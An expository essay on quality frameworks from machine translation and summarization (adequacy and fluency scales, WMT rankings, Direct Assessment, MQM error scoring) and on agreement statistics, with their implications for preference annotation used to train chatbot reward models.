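# Multidimensional quality frameworks from machine translation and summarization, and what they imply for chatbot reward annotation

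## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

A multidimensional quality framework is a scheme for judging a text on several named qualities, called quality dimensions, such as fluency or factual accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarization have built many such frameworks because they had to compare systems whose output could fail in different ways. Chatbot developers now collect similar judgments and train their models on them. An annotator is a person or model that rates, compares or marks up the text.

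### From preference labels to a reward model

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot in several further stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they score the chatbot's responses with the reward model and adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Developers now also train chatbots on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify. For these qualities,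 the reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

Reward annotation usually relies on preference labels, for which an annotator sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Comparing responses can be easier than scoring them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who has no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

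The reward model has to get from these choices to numbers. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores, r₁ and r₂:

probability that the first response wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It uses only which response won, so the reward model has to learn what the annotators were rewarding from thousands of these choices.

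A reward model can easily learn the wrong thing from annotators' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an annotator may pick a response because it is longer and looks more helpful, or because it sounds confident even though the answer is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones, and a reward model can then learn to treat length as a proxy for quality.

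Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example in which two judges prefer the same response for conflicting reasons. The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. One response lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war, while the other mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. A human annotator prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies. A model acting as judge also prefers the first, but it mistakenly considers both factually correct and chooses the first for its better structure. The label records only the preference, so it doesn't reveal the model's mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that any two-way choice carries this risk. Wrong reasoning seldom produces the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, but a judge with two options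 can pick the right one for almost any reason, or by chance.

An obvious remedy is a deciding-dimension question, which asks the annotator to name the quality that settled the choice, such as accuracy, clarity or tone. Developers could then train a separate score for each quality, or review more closely the choices that rested on presentation alone. The question is worth asking only if annotators can answer it consistently and correctly, and researchers in translation and summarization have had to test their own quality dimensions on both counts.

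### Four ways to collect a judgment

Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Die Brücke bleibt bis Freitag gesperrt", which means that the bridge remains closed until Friday. It produces:

> The bridge stay closed until Thursday.

The sentence has a slip of grammar ("stay" for "stays") and a wrong day. Annotators can record this in several ways.

With **a scale for each dimension**, the annotator gives separate ratings, such as 2 out of 5 for adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation conveys) and 4 out of 5 for fluency (how well formed the language is, regardless of meaning). Summarization researchers often use four scales, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ratings show roughly which dimensions are weak, provided the annotator doesn't also lower the fluency rating for an error in meaning, such as the wrong day.

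**A ranking** compares two or more outputs. Suppose a second system produces "Until Friday the bridge it is staying shut", which has the right day but clumsy English. The annotator has to decide whether the wrong day in the first translation is worse than the awkward sentence in the second. The ranking records which translation the annotator preferred, but not how they weighed the two errors. It also doesn't show whether either translation is good enough to publish. A preference label is a ranking of two items, so it has the same limits.

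**A single overall score** rates the translation on one scale, for instance 45 out of 100. Unlike a ranking, it can show that every candidate is poor. But it still doesn't record how the annotator weighed the translation's strengths and weaknesses, and another annotator could give the same score for different reasons.

With **marked errors**, the annotator highlights "Thursday" as a major mistranslation and "stay" as a minor grammar error. Each highlighted stretch of text is called an error span. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the best-known framework of this kind, a formula then turns the marks into a score. Readers can see from the formula's weights how much each error counts, and they can dispute individual marks.

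All of these methods allow for more than one correct translation. Lommel, Popović and Burchardt (2014), in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, assume that a text has a range of possible translations, from perfectly acceptable to totally unacceptable, and that the purpose of the job affects where a given translation falls in that range. We should therefore expect some disagreement among annotators. The practical problem is to express the amount of disagreement as a number that can be compared between tasks.

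### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but hard to compare across questions with different numbers of options. Two annotators who label at random, using each option equally often, will agree on about half the items with two options, a third with three, and a fifth with five. So 60% agreement is poor on a yes-or-no question but rather better on a five-point scale.

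Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain it as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two annotators make the same choices on 100 pairs of chatbot responses, and both then state whether accuracy or style decided each choice.

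| | Second annotator: accuracy | Second annotator: style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: accuracy** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **First annotator: style** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They give the same reason for 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.7. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each annotator kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. Both would answer "accuracy" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the pairs and "style" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means observed agreement is only two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

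Kappa's correction for chance agreement assumes that annotators without a clear answer choose at random. Lommel and colleagues note that this assumption is debatable and that kappa may therefore understate agreement.

Kappa in its basic form also treats every disagreement alike. That suits "accuracy" against "style", but on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller matter than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the difference into account. It starts from disagreement:

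alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Whoever computes alpha chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical ratings, the usual choice is the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1, and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. Alpha also works with any number of annotators, even when each has labelled only some of the items. It estimates chance agreement slightly differently from kappa, by pooling all the annotators' labels instead of keeping separate proportions for each. The difference seldom matters much. For the hundred pairs above, alpha is 0.397.

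The choice of distance can matter much more. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, calculates alpha for one small set of ratings by four observers as 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha reported without its distance measure is therefore incomplete. In a simpler example from the same guide, two observers rate ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, but alpha is 0.095, barely above chance.

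Marked errors raise a further difficulty, since someone must first decide whether two annotators who highlighted overlapping but unequal stretches have agreed at all.

### How high is high enough?

For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. There are two main conventions for interpreting the values between 0 and 1.

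The more lenient scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. They wanted labels for discussing one medical example, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives their recent form: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.667 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These thresholds are conventions too. Artstein and Poesio trace how computational linguists adopted the lower one from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences, and came to treat it as a target. Krippendorff had proposed it very cautiously,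 and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

The two conventions can lead to opposite judgments of the same result. A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule. The adjective is therefore of very little use without the number. After surveying a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio concluded that deciding what level of agreement is enough for a given purpose was still "little more than a black art".

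### When nearly every item gets the same label

Kappa also depends heavily on how evenly the labels are spread. In the invented cases below, two annotators judge whether each of 100 sentences is fluent. In each case, they agree on 90 sentences, and the ten disagreements split five each way.

| Both answer "fluent" | Both answer "not fluent" | They differ | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
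|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 88 | 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.870 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to just below zero while observed agreement stays the same. In the last row, each annotator labels 95% of the sentences "fluent", so labelling at random at that rate would produce agreement on 90.5% of them, very slightly more than the annotators achieved.

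Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about whether it is a fault. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They see reliability as the ability to tell categories apart, so when one category is very common, the only real test is whether annotators agree on the rare one. The third row supports their view, since each annotator marked seven sentences as not fluent but only two of those sentences were the same. Gwet argues in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that the observed proportions of labels are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, can stay close to the observed agreement in lopsided cases, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates.

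Artstein and Poesio have the stronger argument if the purpose is to find the rare bad sentences. Still, a low kappa on lopsided data does not show that most of the labels are wrong. When nearly all sentences are fluent, two annotators can label the great majority correctly and still have a kappa close to zero. Lopsided labels can also come from the annotators, since *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the same effect to an evaluator who leans towards one answer. A kappa of 0.2 for fluency and 0.6 for adequacy may therefore reflect a system that seldom writes bad grammar, and checking this requires the distribution of the labels.

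### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability that people often confuse. Stability means that one annotator gives the same labels on a second occasion. Replicability means that different annotators, working independently from the same written instructions, give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Kappa and alpha, computed across annotators, measure replicability.

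Labels can be perfectly replicable and still be entirely wrong. Two annotators who know no German may both give the bridge sentence full marks for adequacy, since nothing in the English suggests that the day is wrong. Two annotators judging chatbot responses will likewise agree if both like long answers, or if both fail to check a confident false claim. Krippendorff warns against recruiting coders who are close acquaintances, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus, because these practices raise agreement without making the labels easier for outsiders to replicate. Agreement between two copies of one language model is even weaker evidence, because the copies are more alike than any two people.

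Agreement is also an uncertain guide to how useful labels will be for training. Artstein and Poesio discuss an argument by Reidsma and Carletta that a model can learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements are random, but badly from fairly consistent ones if the disagreements follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern too. Artstein and Poesio accept this but reply that reliability studies are meant to test whether the labels capture something real, since a model may learn a meaningless distinction well.

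A trusted standard is harder to define for preferences, since two reasonable people can want different things from a response. The question of which dimension decided an annotator's choice is more tractable because it has a right answer, at least in principle. Accuracy either affected the choice or it did not. But agreement cannot show which is true. Every annotator might name accuracy, and name it again a week later, even if length determined their choices. Testing this would require changing a response's length without changing its accuracy, then checking whether the annotator's choice changed.

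## Adequacy and fluency scales, and why translation evaluation dropped them

Machine translation researchers at first rated only adequacy, whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original, and fluency, whether it reads well. They used these two separate ratings on and off for about forty years. Then a large study in 2007 found poor agreement on both, and the organisers of the field's main annual competition began asking people which translation was better overall. Chatbot developers may want to make the opposite change, adding ratings of separate dimensions to the overall judgments they already collect.

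### Intelligibility and fidelity

In the 1960s the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences paid the psychologist John Carroll to develop a standard way to measure translation quality. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes his two measures, intelligibility and fidelity to the original, as independent in principle, since a translation can read well and still be wrong.

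Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences from the book at random. His 36 raters were 18 science students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well. No rater saw the same sentence in two translations.

To build the intelligibility scale, Carroll sorted about 200 sentences into nine piles, at what looked to him like equal steps, and then wrote a description of each. Point 9 was "Perfectly clear and intelligible", and point 1 was "Hopelessly unintelligible". At point 5, a reader could work out the general idea with confidence, but only after considerable study. He measured fidelity indirectly, by having raters take what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original (or, for the students, a careful English version of it) and rate how much it added. A 9 meant that the original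 completely changed or reversed the meaning, and a 1 meant that it added nothing. All the raters first practised for an hour on 30 sentences.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility ratings between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. The fidelity averages separated the six translations in almost exactly the same way. Carroll (1966) suggested, in a longer account also titled *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, that intelligibility ratings alone would be enough for practical purposes.

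But Carroll warned that the two ratings matched closely only when averaged over a whole translation, and could differ for single sentences. One human translator had turned "by no means every machine may be called an automaton" into "each machine is far from being called an automaton". The students gave this 8.33 for intelligibility, then rated the correct version 5.67 for how much it added, so they had noticed the error of meaning despite the smooth English. For another sentence, a clumsy machine translation scored 5.33 for intelligibility, yet the correct version added nothing. He therefore advised collecting both ratings wherever a translator or system might be prone to unfaithful translation.

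The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded American machine translation research in the 1990s, settled on a similar pair of dimensions after a more ambitious plan failed. In 1992 it asked panels of professional translators to grade machine output as if a human translator had written it. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that finding enough experts for a week's work was hard, and getting them to reach a consensus was even harder.

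ARPA replaced the panels with ordinary English speakers and two simpler tasks. To rate adequacy, evaluators read fragments of a professional translation, usually shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine translation. To rate fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing the professional translation. In January 1994, 30 evaluators averaged 769 judgments each in a day. They had written and spoken instructions, examples ranging from better to worse, and a practice text. Later that year, the organisers also gave each evaluator different texts for the two tasks to prevent a halo effect, in which a remembered mark influences the next one.

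A third task measured comprehension directly, with multiple-choice questions. Of the three systems tested on Japanese, LINGSTAT scored lowest for both adequacy and fluency, but its readers answered the most questions correctly. The test used only 20 Japanese passages.

### The five-point scales

The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for researchers, wrote the version of the adequacy and fluency scales that became standard. It made them for the annual evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

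| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference translation's meaning the output expresses | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

These labels are much less detailed than Carroll's descriptions. The bridge translation from the previous section, which gets the day wrong, might convey "most" of the meaning or only "much" of it. Denkowski and Lavie give a harder case in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, where one wrong negation reverses the meaning of a long sentence. The scale doesn't specify whether an annotator should answer "most", because nearly every word is right, or "none", because the sentence now means the opposite.

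### The 2007 study

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems. In 2007 its organisers used the competition to test the evaluation methods as well as the systems. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report that more than 100 people served as judges, 75 of them for at least an hour. They spent 330 hours in total and made over 81,000 judgments on translations between English and French, German, Spanish or Czech. Many of the judges came from the competing teams, though they couldn't judge their own systems.

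The judges did three kinds of task, usually with five systems' translations of one sentence on screen. They scored each translation on the two five-point scales, ranked whole sentences from best to worst, or ranked the translations of a single highlighted phrase of up to 15 words. Both kinds of ranking allowed ties. The organisers repeated 10% of the items for the same judge and drew 40% from a common pool to measure how often judges agreed with themselves and with each other.

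They also converted the scores into comparisons. If a judge gave one translation a 4 and another a 2, this counted as a judgment that the first was better. The table marks these results as "recoded".

| Task | Two judges gave the same answer | Assumed chance agreement | Kappa between judges | Kappa of judges with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
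| Adequacy score | 38.0% | 20.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Fluency, recoded | 52.0% | 33.3% | 0.281 | 0.535 |
| Adequacy, recoded | 53.8% | 33.3% | 0.307 | 0.544 |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 33.3% | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Phrase ranking | 69.3% | 33.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 |

Annotators took an average of 26 seconds to score a sentence for fluency and adequacy, 20 to rank a sentence, and 11 to rank a phrase. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that ranking should replace the two scales because it was faster and more reliable. The difference in speed is less impressive than it looks, because scoring a sentence produced two judgments and ranking it produced only one.

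Callison-Burch and colleagues gave two explanations for the poor agreement. First, judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one fluency level from the next, so many made up their own rules or used the scales to rank translations. Second, adequacy and fluency scores were so highly correlated that people seemed to have trouble separating the two qualities, and they wrote that the distinction "might be false".

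### What the numbers support

The best evidence against the scales comes from recoding the scores as rankings. If the judges had differed only in strictness, they would have put the translations in the same order, and this would have produced perfect agreement. Recoding raised kappa only from 0.250 to 0.281 for fluency and from 0.226 to 0.307 for adequacy, so the judges often disagreed about which translation was more fluent or more adequate.

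The comparison is still slightly biased against the scales. Someone ranking two similar translations looks for a difference between them, while someone scoring them may give both a 3 without much thought. If a second judge gives them a 3 and a 4, the rankings derived from their scores disagree, although the two judges might have agreed if asked directly which translation was better.

The length of the text also seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of the question. Moving from scores to sentence ranking raised kappa by 0.123 or 0.147, depending on the scale. Moving from ranking sentences to ranking phrases raised it by a further 0.167. The organisers chose phrases that software could match across all the translations, and these may have been easier to judge. No judges used the adequacy and fluency scales on phrases, so we can't tell how much of the low agreement came from the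 scales and how much from asking for a single score for a long sentence.

Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated these kappas by assuming that judges use every option equally often, which people seldom do. This assumption put chance agreement at one fifth for the scales and one third for ranking. If both judges instead gave the five scores to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the translations, chance agreement would be 0.26, and the kappa for adequacy would fall from 0.226 to 0.162.

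The agreement figures for ranking also relied on a wrong assumption about chance. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, examined the 2010 workshop, whose organisers had again assumed that a third of comparisons would be ties. The true share was 16.8%, which puts chance agreement at 0.374. At that level of chance agreement, the 2007 kappa for sentence ranking would be about 0.33 instead of 0.373. Ranking probably did produce better agreement than the scales, but by how much is uncertain. Basic kappa also treats small and large disagreements equally, which particularly disadvantages a five-point scale.

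The suspicion that adequacy and fluency aren't really distinct has much weaker support, because the correlations behind it compare whole systems rather than sentences. For each of twelve combinations of language direction and text type, the organisers ranked five to eight systems by average adequacy and again by average fluency, and the two rankings had correlations between 0.714 and 1. Systems that ranked high on one scale therefore tended to rank high on the other, but a judge looking at one sentence might still be able to tell an error of meaning, such as a wrong day, from a grammatical slip. Carroll had found the same pattern in 1966 and warned that it disappeared in individual sentences.

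Adequacy and fluency can be separate qualities and still be correlated, as height and weight are. Denkowski and Lavie point out that readers can't extract much meaning from a badly garbled sentence, and that small mistakes in word order or word endings can change what a sentence means.

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) revisited the 2007 inference in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* and found that accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole collection of texts but trade off among different translations of the same passage. An invented example with two source sentences, each translated twice, shows how both can be true.

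| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 5 | 4 |
| Easy | B | 4 | 5 |
| Hard | C | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | D | 1 | 2 |

Across all four translations, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is 0.8, because the translations of the easy sentence score high on both. But for each sentence, the more accurate translation is the less fluent one. A preference label also compares two responses to the same prompt. If chatbot responses behave like translations, a dataset with a high overall correlation could still contain many pairs in which the annotator had to trade one quality for the other.

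### Ranking, and what it left out

NIST responded to the problem by keeping only adequacy, on a seven-point scale. WMT dropped both scales. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) called them "slow and unreliable" and kept the two ranking tasks. They added a yes-or-no question about whether the translation of a phrase was acceptable, which at least preserved an absolute standard. Sentence ranking soon became the main method and remained so until 2016. Annotators were told only to rank the translations from best to worst, with ties allowed.

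Besides improving agreement, ranking let judges separate two translations that differed by a single word, where a five-point scale would often have given both the same score. But judges no longer recorded why one was better. Denkowski and Lavie imagine three translations that are identical except for one word, which the first system mistranslates, the second omits and the third leaves untranslated. Judges can't order these consistently, and a tie doesn't show developers what to fix.

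In the 2007 correlations, the order of the systems under sentence ranking was closer to their order for fluency than to their order for adequacy in nine of the twelve combinations, and closer to adequacy in only two. Judges asked to pick the better translation may have leaned towards the better-written one, but with so few systems in each comparison, this evidence is only suggestive. The workshop's later data can't be used to check this because it stopped collecting separate adequacy and fluency scores.

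The gain in agreement didn't last either. The sentence-ranking figures below come from Denkowski and Lavie for 2007 to 2009, Bojar and colleagues for 2010, and Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, for 2011 to 2014.

| Year | Kappa between judges | Kappa of judges with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 2008 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
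| 2009 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2010 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The 2010 figures include comparisons with a human translation, which judges easily recognised as better. Without those comparisons, agreement between judges was 0.44. By 2013 it was 0.26, almost the same as the 0.250 for fluency scores that had helped to discredit the scales. Denkowski and Lavie attribute the early decline to a growing number of similar systems in the competition, which may explain part of it. Agreement was no better on NIST's single scale, for which Graham and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25.

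Bojar and colleagues found several other weaknesses in the 2010 rankings. When human translations were excluded, judges agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had 20. The official score rewarded ties, so a system could benefit from resembling its competitors. One English-to-Czech system beat or equalled its rivals in 65.6% of comparisons and another did so in 62.1%, but the second had more outright wins, at 49.4% to 45.0%. One judge gave two different ranks to identical Czech sentences from two systems on the same screen, then did so again on a second screen with the two systems in the opposite order.

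Six people judged 63 pairs of translations from two of the Czech systems to see whether a more careful comparison would help. They could prefer either translation, or call both fine or both wrong. All six gave the same answer for only 24% of the pairs. Three judges preferred one system overall and three preferred the other, and the number of pairs each judge called "both wrong" ranged from 9 to 36. Two of the judges were the systems' main developers, and each slightly favoured his own system without knowing which translations it had produced.

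A quiz raised a more basic doubt about ranking. Readers saw short machine-translated texts and answered three yes-or-no questions about each. Readers of CU-TECTO's translations did best, although the system had come only fourth in the official ranking. The quiz used different texts from that ranking, so Bojar and colleagues had a small group rank the translations of the quiz texts too. CU-TECTO again came out among the worst, even though readers had learned the most from its translations of those same texts. Like LINGSTAT's result in 1994, this is a problem of validity, which higher agreement among the rankers would not have solved.

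### Direct Assessment

From 2014 to 2016, its last three years of ranking, WMT calculated the overall standings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to rate video-game players. In 2017 the average of individual scores became the main result (Machine Translate, *Human evaluation metrics*). The scores came from Direct Assessment. Graham and colleagues, who had designed this method for paid online workers, objected that a ranking does not show how much better one translation is than another.

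In Direct Assessment, the worker sees one translation at a time and moves an unnumbered slider, which the computer reads as a score out of 100. Workers can't change earlier answers. Graham and colleagues also brought back adequacy and fluency, which workers rate in separate sessions. For adequacy, workers see a human translation in grey and the machine's in black, and rate how far they agree that "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text." For fluency, they see only the machine's translation and the statement "The text is fluent English." Adequacy scores determine the ranking of systems, and fluency scores break ties and help with diagnosis.

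The method checks whether each worker scores consistently, and doesn't require workers to agree with one another. It adjusts for strictness by subtracting each worker's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. To check consistency, it includes ten exact repeats and ten deliberately damaged copies in each batch of 100 translations. The damaged copies have words missing in the adequacy batches and two words duplicated in the wrong place in the fluency batches. Workers pass if they mark the damaged copies down by clearly more than their scores vary between repeats. For translations from Spanish into English, only 35% of the adequacy batches and 53% of the fluency batches came from workers who passed.

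Graham and colleagues reran part of the 2012 competition this way and got system rankings in line with the original ones. With a similar number of judgments, they could also tell more of the systems apart, because conflicting scores can still be averaged, whereas two conflicting rankings cancel out.

This is a real gain, but only in the consistency of averages. A score for one translation may still be very noisy, and because the method doesn't rely on agreement between workers, there is no kappa to compare with the 0.226 from 2007. That hardly matters in a competition with thousands of scores per system. It matters more for a deciding-dimension question, which is about one annotator's reason for one choice, so there is nothing to average. The damaged copies show that workers notice missing words when asked about adequacy, but not that they ignore bad grammar while doing so.

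Direct Assessment gives one number per translation when annotators answer only the adequacy question, so it has the same limits as any single overall score. Developers would have to ask someone to mark the errors to find out why an annotator lowered a score.

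## How MQM turns marked errors into a score

MQM is a framework that scores a translation from its marked errors. It arose because translation companies were already counting errors to score translations but couldn't agree on what to count.

### From fixed checklists to a shared catalogue

In the 1990s, software companies that ordered translations wanted a businesslike way to decide whether to accept a delivery. Reviewers worked through a list of error types, counted the errors, gave serious ones more weight and converted the total into a percentage. A client might require a score of 99%. Two of these lists became widely used. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA) published one with 25 error types for software and its documentation, and the engineering body SAE International published the other, with seven error types for car service manuals.

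Companies soon applied both lists to texts they didn't suit, and many altered the lists to fit. According to *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014), this made scores impossible to compare, since a text that scored 99% under one list might score 93% under another. Out of inertia, some organisations kept using a list written for a single old project. LISA became insolvent in 2011 while working on a version that users could adapt.

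Researchers on QTLaunchPad, a project funded by the European Union, then compared more than twenty existing schemes and merged their error types into one hierarchical catalogue, which had 108 types in November 2013 and 114 a year later. Each organisation is meant to pick only the types that matter for its texts, usually no more than a dozen. Because each type has a fixed definition, two organisations can still compare results for the types they share.

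Users can also choose how detailed their error categories are. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a text has grammatical errors can use "grammar" as a single category, while a developer looking for faults in a translation system might divide it into several. Lommel and colleagues advise against more detail than the job needs, partly because evaluators find narrow categories harder to tell apart than broad ones.

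### Quality as meeting the specifications

*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013) defines a good translation as one that has the accuracy and fluency its audience and purpose require, and that complies with whatever else the client and translator agreed. The same feature can therefore be an error in one job and acceptable in another, whereas the older lists treated a translation as right or wrong regardless of its use. Leaving words out is normally an error, but subtitlers have to cut because viewers have limited time to read. Clumsy style matters a great deal in an advertisement and hardly at all in a manual for repair technicians. If the manual's specifications list style as unimportant, annotators should leave bad style unmarked.

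Someone therefore has to write the specifications before anyone marks an error. The MQM tutorial page *Preliminary Stage* gives this job to a professional project manager, who should make an educated guess at them if nobody wrote any down. Without specifications, even competent annotators can disagree. For example, Korean grammar has many levels of politeness. If a client orders a translation from English into Korean without saying which level to use, one reasonable reviewer may find the result very good and another may find it inadequate. Chatbot annotators often have this problem, because most prompts don't specify how long or how formal the answer should be.

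Accuracy also has a narrower meaning in MQM than in everyday speech. It means adequacy, or how faithfully a translation conveys its source, regardless of whether the text is true. If an American manual says that an electrical ground wire is bare copper, a faithful German translation is accurate in MQM's sense but wrong for German readers, whose ground wires have green and yellow striped insulation. MQM's developers added a separate category, verity, for such problems. Most chatbot responses have no source text to match, so an annotator who calls one inaccurate usually means something closer to verity than to MQM's accuracy.

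### The catalogue today

The MQM Council, a volunteer body of translation specialists, now maintains the framework and works alongside a community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The group's tasks include updating MQM for generative AI, according to its page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*. Its drafts are not W3C standards, but Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* reports that the error types in an international standard for evaluating translations are aligned with MQM's top level.

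That top level has seven dimensions. The example errors in the table come from the group's *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)*. *MQM Top Level (October 2020)* renamed fluency "linguistic conventions". Verity is now called "audience appropriateness", as in *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation software company Smartling.

| Dimension | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A specialist term is wrong or inconsistent | Two terms for one machine part |
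| Accuracy | The meaning differs from the source | Addition, omission, mistranslation |
| Linguistic conventions (formerly fluency) | The language is badly formed | Grammar, spelling, punctuation |
| Style | The text is grammatical but unsuitable or clumsy | Awkward or unidiomatic phrasing |
| Locale conventions | A format is wrong for the country | Dates, currencies, telephone numbers |
| Audience appropriateness (formerly verity) | The content doesn't suit the readers or their country | A cultural reference they won't understand |
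| Design and markup | The layout is faulty | Cut-off text, broken links |

The boundary between style and linguistic conventions has shifted. In 2020 the group moved grammatical register, such as the choice between formal and informal pronouns, from fluency to style. It also noted that established norms determine what counts as a fluency error, but annotators need guidance to decide whether a point of style is an error.

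### From marks to a score

An MQM evaluation begins with the specifications, which the project manager uses to choose the error types, penalties and pass mark. An evaluator who knows both languages then reads the source and translation side by side, highlights each error, and gives it a type and a severity.

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines four severity levels. A neutral mark records something the evaluator would change but can't blame on the translator. A minor error has a limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is. A major error seriously affects the reader's understanding or use of the text, or appears in a highly visible place. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm. By default, these levels are worth 0, 1, 5 and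 25 penalty points.

Users can also give each error type its own weight, which is 1 unless they change it. The raw score is then:

penalty points = sum over all errors of (severity points × error-type weight)

raw score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

A tutorial page, *Putting the Concrete Example Together* (2025), works through an English translation of a French text about European elections. The evaluator found three major errors (a missing "electoral", the false friend "retained" for *retenus*, and an unwieldy word-for-word phrase) and three minor ones (in a date format, a semicolon and the choice of "draw up"). Each major error counts for 5 penalty points and each minor error for 1, which gives 18 points in 1,300 words and a raw score of 98.6.

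Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the error-free share of the text, which is only loosely true because a major error in a single word counts as five words. A more practical problem is that nearly all usable translations score between 97 and 100. A client might accept a legal text at 99.5 and a technical help page at 97.2, and both numbers are hard to interpret and remember.

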